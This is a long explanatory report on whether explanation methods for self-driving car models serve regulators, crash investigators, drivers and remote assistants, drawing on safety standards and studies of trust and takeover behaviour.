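Crash investigators have a single event to explain and can test suspected causes one by one, provided the company has kept the sensor recording and the exact software version. They have to separate causes from symptoms. A low internal value for "cyclist leaving the kerb" may be why the car braked late, but dusk, the cyclist's jacket or a dirty lens could have caused the low value. Finding hazards before approval is harder because there is no event to replay.

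### Matching explanations to safety standards

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA tested SHAP and a causal graph on disturbed driving clips as part of a larger study of what safety standards require. They worked from four documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The fourth, AMLAS, is University of York guidance on safety arguments for machine learning.

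The team used these documents to derive 19 criteria for evidence, spread over seven stages of a system's life. Hazard identification and incident investigation have four criteria each. Data management and in-service monitoring have three each, and the other five cover setting safety requirements, developing the model and verifying it.

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness in the AI, which causes an error that can spread through the system. Based on this chain, the researchers required an explanation to contain a directed path from an input condition to dangerous behaviour, such as the path from dusk to late braking in the cyclist scene. The other criteria for hazard identification are a measured size for each effect, control for confounding factors (such as different traffic at dusk), and a list of triggering conditions.

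The team then applied every criterion to six classes of method: Grad-CAM heat maps, SHAP rankings, counterfactuals, written reasons, structural causal models, and causal tracing, which follows an effect back to its causes. A method gets 2 points if its type of output inherently contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it cannot. On the criterion about a directed path, a causal model gets 2 because it consists of arrows. A counterfactual gets 1 because it shows one path at a time. SHAP gets 0 because a ranked list has no arrows.

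For each stage, the researchers compared the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best other score) ÷ highest possible score

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the highest possible score is 8. The structural causal model scored 8, and the best of the other methods, the counterfactual, scored 3:

gap = (8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5 percent

The researchers judged causal methods necessary wherever the gap was at least 30 percent. Incident investigation and data management also met this threshold, with gaps of 50 percent each. At the remaining four stages, at least one other method matched or outperformed the causal ones. Across all 19 criteria, the structural causal model never scored 0, while SHAP scored 0 on nine and Grad-CAM on 14.

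The finding about ranked lists is hard to dispute, since making a ranking more accurate doesn't change the kind of information it gives. But the team found no causal models or causal tracing in the two research surveys it consulted, so a company that chose its method by popularity could submit the wrong kind of evidence.

The scores don't measure accuracy, so an explanation can offer the right kind of evidence and still be wrong. A causal model with every arrow in the wrong place would also score 8 out of 8. The team's own causal graph recovered only three of the seven disturbances at its strictest setting. Rain was among the four it missed, so a regulator who accepted the graph as a list of hazards would have overlooked rain. The team's diagnoses from later effects were no better than guesses.

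The plain comparison that revealed all seven effects was a controlled experiment and needed no explanation method, but it did not show how rain changed the path. The researchers accept that a simpler method can be a useful screen when the causal method performs poorly, as long as nobody presents its results as proof of cause and effect.

The 19 criteria also depend on how the team read the standards. It took "causal" evidence to mean evidence about what happens when someone intervenes, and acknowledges that other readings would favour causal methods less. Five criteria are based on what the team thinks the clauses imply rather than what they state. The researchers did the scoring themselves and ran only three of the six methods, on one driving model. Changing any single score by one step would not change the three verdicts, but a reader who interpreted the standards differently might change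 many scores at once. The team proposes that outside experts repeat the scoring, and has committed to downgrading any verdict they contest. Until then, a regulator could reasonably use the method but should check the criteria against the standards herself.

### Explain the black box or replace it?

Some researchers think regulators should not accept explanations of opaque models at all. The argument goes back to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin pointed out that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, the user still doesn't know which cases fall in the other 10 percent.

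An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly but give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Journalists approximated it with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS also used race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, and COMPAS may have used only those. In the same way, a simple model could predict a car's braking from school signs even though the car's network responds to children.

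Rudin would instead build models that people can follow from the start. Three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

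This case is strongest for models that use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and record. Three rules are not enough to drive a car through a city, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. A ban would therefore have little effect on driving models until someone builds an interpretable one that drives as well. The reporting rule could be useful sooner, because a carmaker would have to show how much performance it gains from the opaque design. Rudin also counts partial constraints as a light form of interpretability. Engineers could build the braking stage so that it never brakes less when the gap to an obstacle shrinks, and an inspector could rely on that whenever the car measures the gap correctly.

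Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that people trust human experts whose stated reasons often differ from how they reached their judgment. It cites a study in which radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than without them. But a radiologist can look at the X-ray and overrule the system, while a regulator who approves a driving model can't review each of its later decisions.

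*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations are useful as a source of scientific hypotheses, which researchers then test empirically. Crash investigators could use them the same way. If a SHAP ranking puts the dark jacket near the top, they can replay the scene with a pale one. The paper also cites a proof that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves, which is a good reason to treat a ranking as a lead and not as evidence for approval.

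Practitioners seem to make a similar distinction. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification from German-speaking countries. Several had used explanations to find errors during development. Some expected explanations to matter little for certification, while others wanted them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing. Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. An explanation can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive, so an authority that accepts explanations would also have to require tests of their faithfulness.

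The International Transport Forum's position is closer to Rudin's. It reports that participants at its roundtable discussed steering the industry towards models that are explainable by design, instead of trying to explain existing black boxes. It recommends using explainable AI as far as possible to verify the causes of driving decisions in uncertain and risky situations.

### What does interpretability cost?

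If an interpretable model drives worse, requiring one could cause crashes. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and participants at the Forum's roundtable made the same point. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

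The evidence from driving is limited and mixed. The network that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained for sharper heat maps also drove better in simulation. That is encouraging, but a sharper heat map is still far from enough for an inspector to follow the model's decisions. Gagvani and colleagues used their autoencoder's features to help choose between candidate paths, which reduced the selection error by 3.44 percent.

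Motzkus and Bernhard did find a trade-off between driving quality and interpretability. They chose an autoencoder with 256 features, which they could interpret, although it made their model drive slightly worse. A version with 1,024 features raised the driving score from the original 0.524 to 0.552, but it spread information such as speed and acceleration over more features, which made the information harder to read.

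Some design choices may make a model easier to check. It was easier to trace which features affected which aspect of the driving with the separate scores in GTRS than with the single overall score that iPad focuses on. A regulator could ask for separate scores without demanding that the whole network be interpretable. She would need to know how to read them, though, because GTRS also gives the maximum traffic-light score when there is no traffic light in the scene.

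### Who chooses the explanation?

A carmaker's engineers want the true cause of a fault so that they can fix it, but when the company applies for approval, it has a reason to prefer a flattering explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a system has made its decision, are unsuitable in adversarial situations because the company has too many to choose from.

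Four explanation methods applied to the same prediction by the same model gave markedly different results about which features mattered. A common set of credit data yielded more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Two models made the same prediction about diabetes in 94 percent of cases, yet could have quite different explanations for one of those cases.

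In the dusk scene, a company could report that the car would have braked harder if the cyclist had worn a pale jacket, which makes her clothing sound like the problem. It could also calculate SHAP values relative to a reference scene at dusk, so that poor performance in low light disappears from the ranking. Both explanations would be accurate. Bordt and colleagues showed that companies could choose explanations this way for decisions about people, such as loans, but they did not show that carmakers have done so. A camera image has far more inputs than a loan application, so a carmaker would probably have more explanations to choose from.

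An authority could remove much of this freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the reference scenes before the company runs anything, and by requiring it to report every result. The authority could also choose the scenes itself and keep them secret until the test. A company could still manipulate some explanations, because many explanation methods feed the model unrealistic inputs, and the company could change how the model responds to those without changing how it drives.

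Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can test an explanation could often test the decisions directly. This is clearly right for the jacket, since a tester can put different jackets on a dummy. Looking inside the network is more useful when nobody has thought of the right test, as with the influence of a car ahead on the traffic-light score in GTRS.

How much an outside auditor can check depends on her access:

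- With documents alone, she has to trust the company's selection.
- If she can run the model on scenes of her own, she can check counterfactuals and measure the effect of fog or dusk without seeing the weights.
- To produce heat maps or examine internal features, she needs the network's gradients and internal values, which companies regard as trade secrets.

The International Transport Forum acknowledges that explainable designs may expose intellectual property. It suggests that an independent regulator or a third party could manage investigations and reveal only the data needed for safety. One way is for the company to keep a sealed copy of each approved version on its premises, where the auditor could run tests and take away the results. The auditor would also need proof that the sealed copy matched the software in the cars.

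### From a known failure to an unseen one

An explanation usually starts from something that has already happened, in traffic or in a test. Knowing that a Waymo detected the flood in San Antonio and drove on helps engineers fix the response to floods. It might also prompt them to check other hazards that a car could detect and enter slowly, such as wet concrete. But they still would not know from this which of those hazards the car would mishandle, or how it would respond to a stopped school bus.

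In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. They planted false cues in training data, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and assessed whether three types of explanation would help a user who did not know about the cue. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight influential inputs also sometimes indicated a false cue in models that did not use it, which could lead a regulator to investigate a hazard that does not exist.

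This result may not hold for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare methods on the same task and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Even so, a regulator could not assume that a model was free of false cues just because its heat maps showed none.

A finding about the network's internal workings can apply to events nobody has seen if it describes something the network does in many scenes. The clearest example is Motzkus and Bernhard's finding that iPad makes no measurable use of its rear camera. If this holds generally, the model will not respond to anything visible only in that camera, whether a motorcycle, an ambulance or an object that isn't on any list of test scenarios.

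The influence of a car ahead on the traffic-light score is less conclusive, but it suggests two situations a regulator could test before either causes a crash. The model might misjudge a red light when the car ahead drives through it, or when there is no car ahead.

A finding generalises in this way only if it identifies a cause of the behaviour and the same mechanism is at work in the new scene. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for the second condition. In one task, a language model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits. Researchers already knew which internal values the model used to compare the price with the limits. Huang and colleagues then made the questions less familiar, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

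They took those internal values from an unfamiliar question and inserted them while the model was processing a familiar one. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar question, that answer had probably come from the usual mechanism and was more likely to be correct. Across five tasks, this method was about 14 percent better than earlier methods at telling right answers from wrong ones, on a standard measure. Internal values without a known causal role were less reliable guides on unfamiliar questions.

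An engineer could try something similar with a driving model. Suppose she has shown that one set of internal values makes the car brake for cyclists who leave the kerb. She could take those values from a scene with a mobility scooter and insert them into a familiar cyclist scene. If the car then brakes as it should, the mechanism probably works for mobility scooters too. This would be harder than the price task because the right amount of braking also depends on speed, distance and the road. She would also have to repeat the work after every update that retrained the network.

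Even a finding that generalises does not show how often the failure will happen. A car whose model ignores the rear camera might crash once in 100,000 miles or once in 100 million, depending on how often something important appears only behind the car. A regulator needs data from the road to estimate that rate.

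## Do explanations make drivers and remote staff safer?

Drivers and remote assistants may also get explanations, but they have only seconds to use them, while an engineer can spend a week working out why a car braked late for a cyclist. Tesla and Waymo cars already have displays for communicating with the people inside, and a driving model's written reasons could appear on the same screens. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on the system where it is good and step in where it is not.

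### More trust or better-placed trust

An explanation that makes people trust a car more does not necessarily make them safer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that users have to recognise when a system is reliable and adapt to it, which a change in their average trust does not achieve. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test trust calibration by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it.

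In a hypothetical simulator study, volunteers face 100 scenes. The car handles 50 correctly and fails in the other 50. In each scene, the volunteers either leave the car alone or take over.

| | No explanation | A fluent reason every time | A warning when confidence falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Left the car alone when it was right | 35 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
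| Left the car alone when it was wrong | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

A simple measure of the match is

match = share of correct scenes left alone − share of failures left alone

The match is 40 percentage points both without an explanation (70 − 30) and with the fluent reasons (84 − 44). With the fluent reasons, the volunteers trust the car more and interrupt it less, but they are no better at telling when it is wrong, and they let seven more failures through. The warning raises trust by less but raises the match to 68 points, so a company that reported only the trust ratings would have picked the fluent reasons over the warning.

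### Drivers facing a silent error

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested head-up displays in a Level 2 car that fails without sounding an alarm. Each of 48 drivers met six such failures in a moving simulator, including one in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Drawn over the road, one group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, another saw a green line along its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When the car failed, a box was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both.

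The green line raised trust by 15.5 points compared with no display, and the line and boxes together raised it by 20.8. Drivers' scores ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings right after the car had failed, and it failed equally often for every group. The display had no statistically significant effect of its own on whether or how early drivers took over. Better takeovers could have made the extra trust reasonable, since they would suggest that seeing the planned path helped drivers catch a bad one.

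With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit; the researchers calculated a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve takeovers after silent failures. Conditions on the road had much larger effects than the displays. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later when something initially hid the hazard.

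Wang and colleagues think the displays help indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation. The boxes raised self-reported awareness the most, and drivers who reported more awareness took over more often. However, drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, so those who had just braked in time may have remembered being more alert than they were. The paper is also inconsistent about awareness at night, which is lower in its tables but higher in its discussion.

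The researchers counted a takeover as successful if the driver braked or steered noticeably before the collision, and then skipped the rest of the scene. The average takeover came 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a driver braking at 7 metres per second squared needs to start about one second before the collision to stop in time, so some of these successes might have been crashes on a real road.

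*Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) summarises an older simulator experiment in which wording affected driving. The car could brake by itself, and a voice announced this in advance. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred this message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the combined message, so a company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would have rejected the safest version.

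### What passengers report

Much of the other research measures feelings rather than driving. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) gave 39 people virtual-reality rides in a simulated Level 4 car that announced its reasons aloud. On one ride the reasons were vague. For example, the car explained a stop at a traffic light with "because of the traffic sign", whatever the light's colour. On another they were specific, and one of the 22 announcements contained an error, such as calling a car a van. The specific reasons made no significant difference to how safe or anxious people felt, but gave them a stronger urge to take over the driving.

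Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, added a ride on which half the announcements were wrong. The average ratings for the first two rides are identical in both papers, so the participants were almost certainly the same 39 people.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
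| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

The car drove safely on every ride and nobody could take over, so the extra anxiety served no purpose for a passenger in a driverless taxi. Vague wording keeps people calm by hiding the software's mistakes. That could suit a taxi, but it could be dangerous in a private Level 2 car, because the supervising driver needs to know about those mistakes.

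Wrong explanations also made people think less of good driving. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) showed 232 people, mostly young, videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Participants saw each of their scenarios three times, each time with a different explanation. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". Another version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

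| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather rely on the car than drive | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Comfort relying on it, out of 10 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving, out of 10 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

These effects are large for a few changed words, though seeing the versions side by side probably made the errors more obvious. Losing confidence is reasonable if the wrong word comes from an error in the driving software. If the software has misclassified a pedestrian as a cyclist, for example, a supervising driver has good reason to watch more closely. But if a separate component writes the explanations and the driving doesn't depend on them, the error reveals little about the driving. A driver can't tell which is the case, so the faithfulness of an explanation matters to users as well as engineers.

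People could spot these errors because they could see the pedestrian. A plausible explanation that is wrong about something they can't see would probably reassure them instead. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on other AI systems in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and kept believing the system.

### Two seconds is too short for a reason

An adult reads roughly four words a second, so "Slow down slightly because of the parked van" takes about two seconds to read. That is most of the 2.72 seconds participants needed, on average, to take over. At 72 mph, the car covers about 64 metres in those two seconds. If the sentence is on the central screen, reading it also means looking away from the road, as the driver in San Antonio did before his crash.

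In an emergency, a driver needs to know what to do more than why. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, reports that takeover requests work better when they indicate a path around the hazard than when they point at the obstacle. In the automatic-braking experiment, telling drivers the reason was more useful than telling them the action, but there the car was already braking.

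Explanations may be more useful when nobody is in a hurry. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), an AI coach explained expert driving to 41 people and taught novices performance driving skills. A car could similarly explain its limits before a trip or review a near miss with the driver afterwards.

During the drive, a display of uncertainty, such as a bar that shrinks as the software becomes less sure, could prompt the driver to watch more closely before anything goes wrong. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which drivers shown abstract bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. A different display, a human-like symbol, raised both trust and awareness. Omeiza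 and colleagues mention another, at the edge of the driver's vision, that reduced workload and improved takeovers. Lower trust, as with the bars, can be a good result if drivers take over sooner in the right places.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display of how close a Level 2 car was to its limits. One limit was how hard the car could corner, which depends on its speed and the radius of the bend:

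sideways acceleration = speed² ÷ radius

A car with a digital map can warn the driver well before a bend that its automated steering cannot handle at the current speed. Suppose the steering function disengages when lateral acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared. A bend with a radius of 250 metres produces 2.5 at 90 km/h, which is within the limit, but 3.6 at 108 km/h. Forty volunteers aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator repeatedly over three weeks, using either a display that gave such warnings, combined with sounds and steering-wheel feedback, or a basic visual display. The fuller interface improved their knowledge of the automation and, in some situations, their attention, but their driving did not necessarily improve.

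The cornering limit is also an easy case, because engineers know it in advance. A display can't warn of an error that the software gives no sign of making. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane-keeping systems that fail to warn, points out that the system has to signal when it can no longer detect the lane, and the driver has to act on the signal. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately. If drivers learn to treat a display with no warnings as proof of safety, an error the software makes with high confidence becomes more dangerous than it would be with no display.

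False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles. The display warns of 80 percent of these errors but also gives a false warning every 100 miles. Over 10,000 miles, the driver gets 8 useful warnings and 100 false ones. Only about 7 percent of the warnings are real, so she may well stop responding to them.

### Helping a remote assistant answer yes or no

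The remote assistant in Michigan who had to say whether a school bus had active signals was in a better position to use an explanation, because the car was standing still and a few more seconds would have done little harm. But an explanation such as "waiting because of a possible school bus" would only have repeated the question. It would probably have been more useful to show the assistant a close-up of the lights and stop arms, a replay of the last ten seconds, and a reminder that a wrong "no" could endanger children.

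The software's own estimate might also help, or it might lead the assistant to copy a mistake. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment outside driving, found that showing people the AI's confidence did more than visual explanations to help them follow correct advice and disregard wrong advice. In the school bus case, though, the software requests help because it is uncertain, so its estimate may be least reliable when the assistant sees it.

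There seems to be no published study designed to test whether an explanation makes a remote operator's yes-or-no answer more accurate. Experiments on remote assistance have mostly tested other things. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), 34 people with the qualifications German law requires for the job understood traffic situations well enough to resolve them quickly, even while doing a second task. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people compare three ways of guiding cars past roadworks, with up to four requests at once. For *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 experienced remote operators tried a touchscreen for giving commands.

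Such a study would be fairly easy to run. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who protect drones from cyberattack, uses a suitable method, recording each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. A study of remote assistants would measure how often they correct a wrong answer after seeing a correct estimate from the software, and how often they keep a right answer after seeing a wrong estimate. If an assistant is initially right in 40 scenes where the software is wrong, and changes her answer in 10 of them, the software has introduced 10 errors. Companies already have recordings of real requests to use as test scenes.

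### Testing explanations like any other safety feature

An explanation shown to users can change what they do, just as an alarm or a hands-free mode can. A regulator should therefore treat it as a human-factors intervention and ask for tests with people, even if the explanation is proven faithful to the system's reasoning. Reading it could still distract a driver and cause a crash.

The tests should include failures that the display does not reveal, and measure takeovers, needless interventions and where drivers look. One group should get no explanation, and another should get one with no useful information. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which such explanations still had positive effects on people, so a favourable rating may not depend on the content.

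One simulator session is too short to show whether an explanation has a lasting effect. In a Level 3 simulator experiment by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers' trust fell as soon as the automation failed but then fully recovered. The effect of an on-screen message may also wear off, and only a trial with car owners over several months would show whether it does. A company that later rewords its messages may need to repeat the trial, because a few words were enough to change how people drove in the automatic-braking experiment.
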